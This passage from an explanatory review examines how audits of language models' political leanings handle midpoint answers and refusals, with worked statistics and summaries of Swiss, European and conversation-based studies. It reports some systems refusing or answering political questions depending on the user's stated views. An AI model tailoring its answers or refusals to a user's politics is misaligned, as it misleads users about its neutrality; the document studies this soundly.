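| People | 34.8% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5 | 32.3% | 69.9% |
| Average of all 15 models | 25.9% | 52.1% |

If GPT-5 chose compromises simply because they were compromises, it should have chosen them about equally often whoever wrote them. The researchers shuffled the four options, so a preference for a certain position in the list is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap seems to come from the text of the options or from the dilemmas they belonged to.

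GPT-5 may prefer its own writing, but that wouldn't explain why other models also chose its alternatives much more often. Counting compromises and reframed options together, the increase was 45.1 percentage points for GPT-5, 40.8 for the other closed models and 40.6 for the open ones. Quality may have played a part, since reviewers in separate evaluations generally preferred model-written alternatives to human-written ones, although the model-written ones could be less practical. GPT-5 had also written or expanded the original options, so its alternatives may have matched them better in style.

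These explanations are hard to separate because the two sets of alternatives belonged to different dilemmas. Choi and colleagues call the comparison descriptive rather than causal. A stronger test would create two versions of every dilemma, one with a human-written compromise and one with a compromise written by GPT-5, and show both to the same models.

In the dilemmas that asked for advice, people and models often chose compromises on most subjects, but rarely when someone's safety was at stake. A fixed habit of choosing the middle would not produce that difference. Auditors should also read the middle option before interpreting it, because choosing a workable compromise commits the respondent to a course of action and choosing "neither agree nor disagree" does not.

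### Reversing the statement

Researchers can also keep the same answer options and reverse the statement, as in the example about organised religion. They ask whether the government should do more to reduce differences in income, then whether it should do less. The table shows what four kinds of respondent would answer, and what should happen if the survey drops the middle option.

| Respondent | "Should do more" | "Should do less" | Without a middle option |
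|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the midpoint | Neither | Neither | Has to change both answers |
| Habitually agrees | Agree | Agree | Still agrees with both |
| Wants more redistribution | Agree | Disagree | Still switches sides |
| Wants current policy to continue | Disagree | Disagree | Still disagrees with both |

A person who thinks the government already does the right amount should reject both statements, so they can give the same answer twice without contradicting themselves. Centrists in the American minimum-wage survey showed their moderation this way. A researcher who counts every repeated answer as a contradiction would mistake these centrists for respondents who habitually disagree.

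A single pair of statements is weak evidence, because random answers often look consistent. A model that picks among five options at random, with equal probability, has a 40 per cent chance of agreeing with any statement and a 40 per cent chance of disagreeing. It would take opposite sides on the two statements 32 per cent of the time, as a respondent with a view would, and the same side on both another 32 per cent of the time. In the remaining 36 per cent, it would choose the midpoint at least once. An auditor therefore needs many pairs, and should report the share of midpoint answers along with the contradictions, because a model that always chooses "neither" would otherwise appear perfectly consistent.

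The order of the answers can also interfere with this test. Suppose a model always picks the last option. If the options are "yes" and then "no", it rejects both a statement and its opposite. If "no" comes first, it accepts both. A researcher who used only one order would conclude that the model tends to say no, or tends to say yes, when it has neither habit. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, argues that the bias reported in models' moral verdicts comes from these two features of the question, not from shifts in moral judgement. Researchers can check for this by asking about both statements in both orders. A model with a view would change its answer only when the statement is reversed, while one that always picks the last option would change its answer only when the order is reversed.

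## An item-response study that measures avoidance before ideology

Many audits give each language model a single political score that combines its leaning with any tendency to avoid taking sides. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) estimated the two separately, measuring first how readily a model avoids political statements and then which way it leans when it responds. ChatGPT 3.5 avoided taking a stance 92.55 per cent of the time. Wachter and colleagues concluded that some off-the-shelf models are far less ideological than earlier studies had claimed.

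Their method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams and questionnaires.

### How item response theory works

The number of correct answers is a poor measure of a student's ability if some students get harder questions than others. Item response theory instead treats the chance of a correct answer as depending on both the student and the question. In its two-parameter version, which *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies to tests of language models, the formula is

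probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and e is about 2.718. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the question separates stronger students from weaker ones. If θ is one unit above b, the chance is 73 per cent when a is 1 and 88 per cent when a is 2. A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that best explain all the students' answers.

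The same formula works for opinions, with θ as a position from left to right and "agree" in place of a correct answer. Fowler and colleagues use a formula of this form for voters with one-dimensional views. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the scale for θ has no natural zero or unit, so researchers have to choose both. A score of 1.5 therefore means little except in comparison with other scores on the same scale.

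### The statements and the missing middle category

Wachter and colleagues wrote 105 statements on economic and social issues, such as taxes, abortion, immigration and guns. They tested ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small Meta model with about a billion parameters. For comparison, they fine-tuned (trained further) one version of each to write like an American liberal and another to write like a conservative. The fine-tuning used at most a few dozen example questions and answers. Each of the six models responded to every statement 105 times.

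The models replied in their own words, and another model, Mistral-Small, sorted the replies into "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree", "strongly disagree" and "prefer not to answer". The models never saw "prefer not to answer" as an option, so the study does not measure how often they would choose it from a list.

Wachter and colleagues left out a middle category, partly because people choose the middle for many different reasons. They also cite a 2005 study by Robert Johns, which found that a middle option makes survey answers more valid on topics where many people are truly neutral, but less valid on polarising topics like the ones their statements cover.

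Measuring avoidance first keeps refusals from being counted as moderate opinions, but it leaves centrist answers without a clear category. One statement puts economic growth ahead of economic equality, and another reverses the order. A reply that gives the two equal weight expresses a definite view, but Mistral-Small could only code it as avoidance or mild disagreement. Both-sides answers have no category of their own either, so "avoidance" in this study can include hedges as well as refusals. It may also include replies that don't address the statement, which a very small model is likely to produce.

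### Two scores for each model

The first stage applies the two-parameter formula to the question of whether a model avoids a statement:

probability of avoiding = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

A high θ now means the model is evasive. A statement with a high β gets a response from all but the most evasive models, and α measures how well the statement separates evasive models from the rest. Wachter and colleagues call this θ an "alignment score", but it is unrelated to OpinionQA's alignment score and is easier to think of as an avoidance score.

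The second stage uses only the replies that took a side. It estimates a new θ, for political direction, with a generalised partial credit model. This applies the same kind of formula to each pair of neighbouring answers:

probability of the answer further right, given one of the two = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βj)))

The four answers have three steps between them, and each step j has its own threshold βj. The step from "agree" to "strongly agree" can be larger than the step from "disagree" to "agree", and the sizes can differ between statements. The formula printed in the study differs slightly because it compares each answer with all those beyond it. *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) classifies this kind of formula as a sequential model. The choice of model affects what the thresholds mean but not the separation of avoidance from direction.

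Before fitting the second stage, the researchers reversed the scoring of 53 statements for which they considered agreement left-wing. This leaves the statements almost evenly balanced, so a model that agreed with everything would not look strongly partisan. Some of the coding is questionable. For instance, agreeing that migrants who are allowed to stay should be grateful counts as left-wing.

### Two models with the same average

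In an invented example, two models respond to 100 statements. An auditor scores strong left-wing answers as −2, mild left-wing answers as −1, avoidances as 0, mild right-wing answers as 1 and strong right-wing answers as 2.

| Model | Avoids | Strongly left | Mildly left | Mildly right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 50 | 30 | −0.20 |
| B | 80 | 8 | 8 | 4 | −0.20 |

Model A usually gives a mild answer, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, while model B rarely answers and leans clearly left when it does. The average score makes them look equally moderate.

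For simplicity, suppose that all the statements have the same properties, with α equal to 1 and β equal to 0 in the first stage. A model's avoidance score is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of its avoidances to its answers, which is −1.39 for model A and 1.39 for model B.

For the second stage, let α be 1 again and let the three thresholds be −1, 0 and 1. The direction score that best fits the answers is −0.16 for model A, close to the centre, and −0.97 for model B. Model B's score is less certain because it rests on only 20 answers. Its standard error is 0.29, compared with 0.13 for model A.

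Reporting the avoidance rate and the average of the answers would also distinguish these models. Item response theory is more useful when the statements differ, for example in how many people support them. If model B had answered only statements that nearly everyone supports, such as healthcare for children, a simple average would make it look more left-wing than it is, but the second stage could account for this.

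### Avoidance rates and political scores

The table shows how often the real models avoided taking a side.

| Version | ChatGPT 3.5 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.55% | 55.02% |
| Fine-tuned to the left | 0.42% | 3.54% |
| Fine-tuned to the right | 1.66% | 12.56% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the avoidance, whichever side the examples took. The statement putting growth ahead of equality contributed most to the avoidance score. The best indicators of political direction were the statements that everyone should get state-funded healthcare and that the free market gives businesses enough incentive to pursue the greater good.

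Both original models' political scores fell between those of their left-wing and right-wing versions, which Wachter and colleagues interpret as balance. This is a weak test of balance because the comparison models were trained to be partisan, so a model with an ordinary liberal or conservative lean could also fall between them. The researchers acknowledge that their method measures bias only relative to these comparison models.

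The study reports an R² (the share of variation that a statistical model explains) of 0.864 for the first stage and 0.896 for the second. These high values don't show that the scores would work for other language models, because the study treats 105 attempts by each of six models as 630 respondents, and repeated attempts by the same model are likely to be very similar. The published rates imply that which model wrote a reply accounts for about 60 per cent of the variance in whether it counted as avoidance.

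### What the second stage assumes about missing answers

ChatGPT 3.5 took a side on only about eight of the 105 statements in a typical run, and it supplied fewer than 2 per cent of the answers used in the second stage. Using those few answers to describe its overall leaning requires assuming that, once the model's political position and the properties of the statements are taken into account, whether it avoids a statement does not depend on which side it would have taken.

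In the invented example, model B's 20 answers average −1. If it were forced to respond to the other 80 statements and gave a mild right-wing answer to each, its overall average would be 0.60. The second stage would still place it on the left, because that stage uses only the original 20 answers.

Wachter and colleagues' own results give some reason to doubt the assumption. In both model families, the right-wing versions avoided statements about four times as often as the left-wing versions. The comparison isn't clean, because the training also differed. The left-wing Llama had 16 training examples and the right-wing one had 33.

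Other studies also find that avoidance depends on what a model would have to say and to whom. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B a survey about abortion and had it play women of different backgrounds. It refused 75 per cent of the time for personas whose race was "Other" and 8.1 per cent for White personas. Some refusals were objections to answer options that stigmatised people who had had abortions, so they could remove answers from one side in particular. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Gemma's refusals on climate change and vaccines went to sceptical users, and it uses bounds to allow for such selective answering.

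### Small models, newer models and other kinds of moderate

Llama 3.2 1B is a poor guide to larger models. It gave the same number for every item on the personality questionnaire that Meyer and colleagues used, even items with opposite meanings. Wachter and colleagues avoided that problem by collecting free text, but such a small model may still write replies that have little to do with the statement.

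Avoidance in newer models may also vary too much for a single score to capture. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), Google's Gemini refused in 98 per cent of cases to say how it would vote when given brief descriptions of Swiss referendums in German, but in only 13 per cent when given the full context. The first stage would give Gemini a very different avoidance score in each format.

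Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, applied item response theory and related methods to 43 models, from the same small Llama to much newer systems. They compared the models' answers with those of American voters, legislators and Supreme Court justices. On policy questions from a voter survey, all 41 models in that analysis fell on the Democratic side.

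The prompts told the models to answer as a US voter, in a single word such as "support" or "oppose". When the researchers instead asked for answers "as an LLM", several models declined to take a position on many questions. Some models may therefore avoid politics when they can but lean left when a prompt requires an answer. Such models could have high avoidance rates without being politically balanced.

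Aldahoul and colleagues also dealt with avoidance before showing the models' positions. Their figure comparing the models with the justices omits any model that answered "neither" in more than half the cases, which leaves 32 of 40. This prevents readers from mistaking frequent abstention for moderation, but anyone who looks only at the figure will not see the models that abstained most.

A score near the centre can also come from strong opinions that cancel out, as with the voters Broockman described. Wachter and colleagues' second stage combines economic and social issues into a single score, so a model that was strongly right-wing on taxes and strongly left-wing on abortion could look much like a centrist. Separate economic and social scores would help distinguish such a model from a centrist.

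### Response trees from human surveys

Survey researchers have a more general method for separating answering habits from opinions. Item response tree (IRTree) models treat a rating as the result of several smaller choices. *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019) cites early versions from 2012 by De Boeck and Partchev and by Böckenholt.

On a scale with five options, a common version first asks whether the respondent chooses the midpoint. If not, it asks whether the answer is on the agreeing or disagreeing side, and then whether it is extreme. The probability of a particular answer is the product of the probabilities along the way:

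probability of "strongly agree" = P(not the midpoint) × P(agreeing side) × P(extreme)

Suppose a respondent has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the midpoint. If they don't, they have a 70 per cent chance of agreeing and a 20 per cent chance of giving an extreme answer. Their chance of answering "strongly agree" is then 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 5.6 per cent, and their chance of answering "agree" is 22.4 per cent. Each of the three choices has its own formula, like those above, and its own θ, so the respondent gets separate scores for favouring the midpoint, for political direction and for giving extreme answers.

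*A psychometric modeling approach to fuzzy rating data* (2021) describes the simplest such tree, which first separates "perhaps" from the other answers and then "yes" from "no". Wachter and colleagues' method has a similar structure, with avoidance in place of "perhaps" and four levels of agreement in place of "yes" and "no". Both methods share a weakness, which is that someone who chooses the midpoint gives no direct evidence of which way they lean on that question.

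The choices need not come in this order. *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models* notes that some trees begin with agreement or disagreement, and that the order does not represent a sequence of mental steps. *Investigating Heterogeneity in Response Strategies* uses a tree in which the respondent's attitude also affects whether they stay neutral. This tree describes centrists better than one that attributes every midpoint answer to habit, since centrists choose the middle because of their opinions.

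No published study appears to have applied IRTree models to language models. Researchers have used other kinds of item response theory, as in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), which measures how far models exaggerate their good qualities on personality tests. Audits of answering habits tend to report simple percentages. In *Probable but Not Valid*, for example, 27 per cent of people's answers were at the ends of the scale, compared with 2.4 per cent of gpt-5.4-mini's. An IRTree analysis could show whether a language model like this avoids extreme answers on every subject or only on some.

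It could also include refusal as a choice separate from the midpoint and estimate whether models that refuse more often lean to one side. Wachter and colleagues fitted their two stages separately, so they did not estimate that relationship, and six models would be too few to do so reliably. A better test would give dozens of models statements on many unrelated subjects, with both a midpoint and a way to decline.

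## Two European audits of 2026 that filled in or dropped refusals

Most audits do not estimate avoidance separately. When a model gives no usable answer, researchers usually fill in a value or exclude data. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, which compares language models with Swiss politicians, replaces missing questionnaire answers with the midpoint of the scale. Wightman and colleagues compared models with people across Europe and removed every question that at least one model always refused.

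### A midpoint that nobody could choose

The Swiss study uses Smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates who have answered the same policy questions. One question is whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The possible answers are "yes" (scored as 100), "rather yes" (75), "rather no" (25) and "no" (0). The analysis covers 67 questions, 66 models and 184 members of parliament from six parties.

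Joel Barmettler, the study's author, told the models to reply with one of the four answers and nothing else. If a reply contained no readable answer, he entered 50, which no politician could have given because Smartvote has no middle option.

The study measures how well a model agrees with a party using squared differences:

agreement = 100 × (1 − the average of (model's answer − member's answer)² / 100²)

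A refusal filled in as 50 is 50 points from both a firm "yes" and a firm "no". The squared difference is 2,500, a quarter of the maximum, so agreement is 75 per cent with either answer. The table compares this with a score based on absolute differences.

| Member's answer | Agreement with a filled-in 50, squared differences | Agreement with a filled-in 50, absolute differences |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | 75% | 50% |
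| "Rather yes" or "rather no" | 93.75% | 75% |

A model that refuses a question therefore still gets at least 75 per cent agreement with every party on it. As with the alignment score, the midpoint agrees most with the least extreme groups, which here are the parties whose members avoid firm answers.

In one part of the analysis, Barmettler compared the models with each party's average answer instead of its individual members' answers. If half of a party's members say "yes" and half say "no", their average is 50, so a refusal filled in as 50 matches it exactly. A refusal can therefore match a deeply divided party better than a united one.

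### Why the left-leaning result survives

On Smartvote, the models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Many departed from this pattern, most often by agreeing most with the Green Liberals. *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024) had also found ChatGPT closest to that party.

The filled-in answers are unlikely to have caused the lean to the left. They favour parties that give mild answers, which Barmettler associates with the centre, so they probably made the models look less left-wing than they were. Their effect is also limited, because he excluded models that refused more than a quarter of the questions. For a model just under that limit, they could still favour a party whose members all gave mild answers over one whose members all gave firm answers by about 5 points. The main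 models preferred the Social Democrats to the Centre party by only 4 points on average.

Barmettler also recalculated agreement using absolute differences, and the left-to-right pattern kept its direction for all 66 models. This is a useful check on how the formula treats the answers that models gave, but it doesn't remove the effect of the filled-in answers. The advantage they give mild parties grows from 18.75 to 25 points, as the table shows.

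Another check replaced the filled-in 50s with 0, 25, 75 or 100. It used a map of political positions that Barmettler had built from the politicians' answers. With every replacement value, the models remained to the left of the average member of parliament, by a statistically significant margin.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't test the most extreme possibilities. "Yes" is the left-wing answer to some questions and the right-wing answer to others, so replacing every missing answer with 100 adds some answers of each kind, which partly cancel out. Proper bounds would require setting every missing answer to its left-wing value, and then every one to its right-wing value.

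The limit on refusals also excluded some of the most evasive models. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 83.6 per cent of the Smartvote questions. If Barmettler had kept it, the filled-in answers alone would have given it about 63 points of agreement with every party. Excluding it avoids this distortion, but the results then describe only models that usually answer.

### Real referendums, answered yes or no

Barmettler next gave nine leading models 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main version, each model read a short official summary in German and had to vote yes or no. He compared the votes with the parties' official recommendations. Gemini refused almost every time in this version, so he excluded it again, which left eight models. He left out the few refusals by other models.

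The models no longer agreed most with the left. Five of the eight were closest to the Centre party, and Claude was closest to the Green Liberals. On average, their agreement with the Centre was 22 points higher than with the Social Democrats.

The main statistical test compared the left-to-right trend in each model's agreement on Smartvote with its trend on the referendums. The change had a p-value of 0.008, the smallest possible with eight models. But this test shows only that the trend changed, not that agreement peaked at the centre. No individual model had a statistically significant trend on the referendums.

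Two models mostly voted no. Grok voted yes on three of the 48 referendums and Mistral on eight. Barmettler classified 23 proposals as progressive and 17 as conservative. Grok rejected 91 per cent of the progressive proposals and 94 per cent of the conservative ones, while Mistral rejected 78 and 88 per cent. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant for either model, so he interprets the pattern as a bias against change rather than a lean to the left or right.

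### How voting no can look like centrism

If a model always votes no, its agreement with a party is the share of votes on which the party recommended no. Its closest party is therefore the one that recommended no most often, whatever its reasons, and that depends on what is on the ballot.

Swiss citizens can collect signatures to propose a change to the constitution (a popular initiative) or to force a vote on a law that parliament has passed. Voting no preserves the current rules in both cases. A no voter usually agrees with the centre parties on an initiative, but disagrees with the parliamentary majority on a law it passed.

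Suppose there are 20 votes, and a centre party opposes every initiative and supports every law passed by parliament.

| Votes | Left party | Centre party | Right party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 left-wing initiatives | Yes | No | No |
| 6 right-wing initiatives | No | No | Yes |
| 3 laws challenged by the left | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 laws challenged by the right | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agreement with a model that always votes no | 45% | 70% | 55% |

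The model looks like a centrist even though its answers don't depend on what the proposals say. If the 20 votes were instead three initiatives from each side and seven laws challenged by each side, it would agree with the left and the right on 50 per cent of votes each and with the centre on 30 per cent, so the same habit would look like opposition to the centre.

Real Swiss ballots have included more popular initiatives than challenged laws in some periods and fewer in others. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office counts 234 initiatives and 210 votes on challenged laws from 1848 to 2024. For the parliamentary term from 2019 to 2023, Heidelberger, Gerber and colleagues (2023) count 13 initiatives and 21 challenged laws in their review, *APS-Rückblick auf die 51. Legislatur*. With such a mix, always voting no would not by itself bring a model close to a party that supports what parliament passes.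 It could still move a model away from left-wing parties, whose recommendations, according to Barmettler, disproportionately favour change.

*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) found the opposite pattern. With no persona beyond that of a helpful assistant, Llama3-70B and Qwen-72B each voted for 43 of 47 proposals. Their votes most closely matched those of the Socialists and Democrats and the liberal group Renew. The paper links this to earlier findings of left-leaning bias, but a model that habitually votes yes will match whichever groups support the most proposals.

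Mistral's caution also varies by language. It voted yes 17 per cent of the time in German and 82 per cent in Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages. Barmettler dropped the 42 per cent of Romansh questions that Mistral refused, and counting them as no votes would reduce the Romansh figure to about 48 per cent. Either way, the model voted yes far more often in Romansh, which is hard to reconcile with a settled preference for the status quo.

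### What a habit of voting no leaves unexplained

In German, the other six models voted yes on 45 to 65 per cent of the referendums. DeepSeek's votes matched the Centre party's recommendations 88.4 per cent of the time, far more often than coin tosses or a fixed answer would be likely to. Something about the individual proposals must have influenced these votes.

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models favour progressive principles but become more cautious when given a specific bill with its costs. He predicts a similar shift to the right in other countries. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, provide some evidence against this. They had models vote on thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, and still found mostly centre-left positions on economic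 questions. However, their models were older and mostly small, and were given only the action each motion proposed, so they may have had less reason to consider costs.

The change of answer scale could also have affected the ranking of the parties. Barmettler argues that reducing four answers to two lowers agreement but can't reverse its left-to-right direction. The order of two individual parties can still reverse, however. Suppose a model always answers "rather yes". One party says "yes" to 60 per cent of the questions and "no" to the rest, and another says "rather no" to 60 per cent and "rather yes" to the rest. Under the squared-difference score, the second party leads by 85 to 73.75. If all the answers are reduced to yes or no, the first party leads by 60 to 40. Rescoring the Smartvote answers as yes or no would show whether the change affects the ranking of the real parties.

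The models may also have memorized the referendum results. GPT-5.4's answers matched 47 of the 48. Barmettler considers memorization a serious problem for this comparison but much less of one for the comparison with parties, since knowing a result doesn't determine which party a model's answers match.

Results and party recommendations are related, however. In the 2019–2023 term, voters rejected 10 of the 13 initiatives and accepted 14 of the 21 challenged laws. A model that repeated those results would have agreed 71 per cent of the time with a party that opposed every initiative and supported every law. It would have seemed fairly centrist simply because Swiss voters often took centrist positions.

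To test whether the models were recalling results from memory, Barmettler compared how well each one matched votes held before and after its release. Command A matched 80 per cent of the earlier results and 75 per cent of the later ones, and Llama matched 75 and 62.5 per cent. Neither drop was statistically significant, but each model had only eight later votes, so a single vote changed the later figure by 12.5 percentage points. Both models also matched the results far less often than GPT-5.4 did overall, so they are weak evidence about whether GPT-5.4 was relying on memory.

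The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, as Barmettler (2026) notes in *The Invisible Coalition Partner*, a summary on his website. The code and data are public, so others could rescore the missing answers. The shift away from the left is so far better established than its cause.

### Questions removed from the European comparison

Wightman and colleagues selected 47 questions about values and opinions from the European Social Survey. Three of these came in three versions, making 53 questions in all. The researchers put the questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, without giving them a list of answers to copy or telling them to avoid explanations.

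Keeping only each model's most common answer from 20 attempts at a question simplifies the results but hides how consistently the model gave it. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 76.9 per cent of the questions it answered, compared with 15.1 per cent for DeepSeek V4.

The audit dropped eight of its 53 questions because at least one model never answered them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left seven unanswered, and Claude Opus 4.7 left five. All the DeepSeek and Mistral models answered every question at least once, but the audit dropped the same eight for them too, so that every model would be judged on the same set.

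The dropped questions included the two that people most often left unanswered. Among respondents, 14.9 per cent did not place themselves on a left-right scale, and 13.2 per cent did not say how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. Every other question had a non-response rate below 10 per cent. Dropping these two makes the data more complete but removes the most direct question about political position. If the researchers had instead filled in the midpoint, models that refused to place themselves would have counted as centrists.

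### The groups the models matched

On the remaining questions, the models were closer to people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs, and to people who were interested in politics or not religious. Protestants had the highest scores of any religious group, 0.051 above Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. The gap between countries was wider, with Sweden 0.09 above Bulgaria. The study does not report separate scores for people on the left, in the centre and on the right, so it does not show whether the models resembled moderates.

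A preference for middle answers may explain part of the pattern. The models' overall scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, and the two highest were from Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which the researchers say tend to choose the midpoint. The researchers conclude that differences in how strongly groups express themselves do not explain the main results but could matter for some groups.

As in the invented ten-question survey, removing questions could have made the groups look more alike. Wightman and colleagues suggest that religious people may have scored lower because of questions about gender equality and gay rights, which most models refused or answered in favour of equal rights. If many of those questions were among the eight removed, the gap between religious and non-religious people was probably wider on the full set.

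The overall scores suggest that the excluded questions differed from the rest. DeepSeek V4 scored 0.632 on the full set and 0.608 on the reduced one, which implies a score of roughly 0.75 on the eight excluded questions. Claude Opus 4.7's score barely changed, from 0.746 to 0.745. These scores are averages over the whole population, so they do not show which groups gained or lost from the exclusion.

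The researchers also tested how much their results depended on variation in the models' replies. They repeatedly resampled each model's 20 answers and the survey respondents, then recalculated the scores. DeepSeek V4's score could plausibly be between 0.594 and 0.650, but the differences between groups stayed much the same.

That check still excluded the eight missing questions. Some samples contained only refusals for other questions too, so the comparison used between 41 and 45 of the original 53. The five DeepSeek and Mistral models answered every question at least once, so a direct test could compare their scores for each group with and without the eight questions.

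## Conversation audits that count refusals as a separate outcome

The European audits gave the models no information about the person asking. In ordinary use, people often reveal something of their politics before they ask for an opinion, and a model may then answer some people and refuse others. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, a preregistered experiment by Joan Timoneda of Purdue University, tests for this difference in 7,500 scripted conversations and counts refusals as a separate outcome.

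### Scripted users with different politics

In July 2026, Timoneda chose six systems to test: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Google's Gemma 4. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

Each scripted user sends seven messages before asking for the system's view. On abortion, the user says hello, mentions having to decide how to vote, gives their views in three messages, sums them up and says thanks. The strongly conservative user wants a ban with no exceptions, and the strongly liberal user wants abortion to be legal without restriction. Three others fall in between, one of them undecided. The user then asks "So should abortion be legal?" and presses twice for a direct answer, whatever the system has said. In other conversations, the user asks the question without any introduction,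 which gives the system's default answer.

Each combination of system, topic and type of user had 50 conversations. Within a topic, only the user's stated views changed, so they probably caused any large difference in how often a system refused.

The users never named a party, but the systems inferred their general politics. When users later asked to be placed on a scale from conservative to liberal, the systems that gave a number mostly put them in the right order. The systems differed in how often they gave a number. In the abortion conversations, Grok gave one 248 times out of 250, and GPT-5.5 only 73 times.

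### When a balanced answer counts as a refusal

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged the answers, first sorting them into three categories. An answer takes a position if the system gives a view as its own, and is a refusal if the system gives no view of its own. The third category is for answers that present one side as plain fact, which is how most systems answered on climate change. The study scores these the same way as positions.

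The study counts a balanced answer as a middle position if the system answers that it thinks both sides have real merit and wouldn't pick one. If the system replies that it can't take sides and then describes what each side believes, the study counts the answer as a refusal, regardless of length. On abortion, Gemma refused first with long answers describing both sides and then, under pressure, by replying that the question has no objective answer.

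The British survey on "neither" answers made a similar distinction, but its interviewers could ask people what they meant. Here the judges have only the wording, so they can put two answers with the same arguments for each side in different categories because one begins with "I think". A reader may get much the same impression from both.

The judges then scored each non-refusal from 0 to 10. On abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases. A 5 is a real compromise, such as legal abortion with a time limit and some conditions. Refusals get no score in the main analysis, but Timoneda repeats the calculations with every refusal scored at 5, which shows the effect of imputing the midpoint.

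### Abortion answers with and without the refusals

The table shows how often each system refused when asked about abortion, and how far its average answer moved with each step toward a more liberal type of user. Four steps separate the strongly conservative user from the strongly liberal one.

| System | Refused | Movement per step, answers only | Movement per step, refusals scored at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
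| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| Mistral | 78% | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Grok | 85% | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Claude | 92% | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Gemma | 100% | none | none |

When DeepSeek answered strongly conservative users, it nearly always endorsed a complete ban, and its answers averaged 0.09. Its answers to strongly liberal users averaged 8.21. But it answered only 16 per cent of the first group's questions and 26 per cent of the second's. If refusals are scored at 5, the midpoint, the averages become about 4.2 and 5.8. Both fall within the 4 to 6 range that Timoneda preregistered as neutral, so an auditor who scored refusals this way would call DeepSeek a moderate.

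Grok and Mistral lean in opposite directions when they answer. Grok's averages ran from 0.07 for strong conservatives to 4.05 for strong liberals, so even strong liberals got fairly restrictive answers. Mistral's averages ran from 6.65 to 8.35. Scoring refusals as 5 shifts the ranges to roughly 4.3 to 4.8 for Grok and 5.2 to 6.0 for Mistral, which removes most of the difference between them.

Claude took a position in 35 per cent of its classified answers to strongly conservative users (48 of 139) and in 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. The positions were moderate on average, so scoring the remaining answers at the midpoint makes Claude look the same for every user and hides that it took positions more often with strongly conservative users.

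Claude may not have been reacting to conservatism itself, since it rarely answered moderate conservatives. The strongly conservative user had just demanded a ban without exceptions, and all of Claude's replies to that message argued for exceptions such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. Claude may have been more willing to take a position because the demand was so extreme. But the strongly liberal user's demand was also absolute, and Claude answered it far less often.

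On climate change, the same scoring rule has the opposite effect. Gemma answered sceptical users only a little over half the time, but when it did, it almost always followed the science. Its answers to strong sceptics averaged 9.47, where 10 is the scientific consensus. Scoring the refusals at 5 lowers the average for sceptics and raises Gemma's movement per step from 0.20 to 0.69. Gemma would then seem to be adapting its answers to please sceptics, although most of that movement comes from its refusals.

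Midpoint scoring can also hide a change between two versions of a system. Timoneda had saved conversations from February 2026 in which Grok 3 answered the same abortion script. With refusals scored at 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. Among the answers that took a position, the average for strongly liberal users fell from 9.24 with Grok 3 to 4.41 with Grok 4.3. These figures come from 34 and 44 answers, scored only by GPT-5.5, but the drop is large.

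### Asking again, and listening earlier

A system's refusal rate depends partly on how many times the user asks. On Catalan independence, DeepSeek answered 19 per cent of the time at first, then 95 and 97 per cent on the second and third attempts, when the user pressed. Mistral's answer rate rose from 1 to 13 to 61 per cent. An audit that stopped after one question would have found DeepSeek highly reluctant to answer, although it refused only 35 per cent of the time over all three attempts.

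A system that refuses a direct question may already have shown a leaning in earlier replies, which a survey-style audit would not record. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda had the judges score the replies to the user's opening statements about abortion, with 5 meaning no leaning. DeepSeek's replies to the last statement averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals, but it then refused about three-quarters of the direct questions. Gemma refused every direct question, but averaged 7.03 in reply to the strongly liberal user's third statement.

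### How much the missing answers could matter

Timoneda uses two kinds of bounds to see how much the refused questions could change the gap between a system's average answer to strongly liberal users and its average answer to strongly conservative ones.

Worst-case bounds put every missing answer at one end of the scale or the other, as in the income example. DeepSeek answered 26 per cent of the strong liberals' questions, with an average of 8.21. If the other 74 per cent had all been 0, the average would have been about 2.1. If all its missing answers to strong conservatives had been 10, their average would have been about 8.4. The gap would then be about −6.3, with conservatives getting the more permissive answers. Under the opposite assumptions, it would be about 9.5. Bounds this wide can't show which group got the more permissive answers, and any system that refuses most questions will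 have similarly wide bounds.

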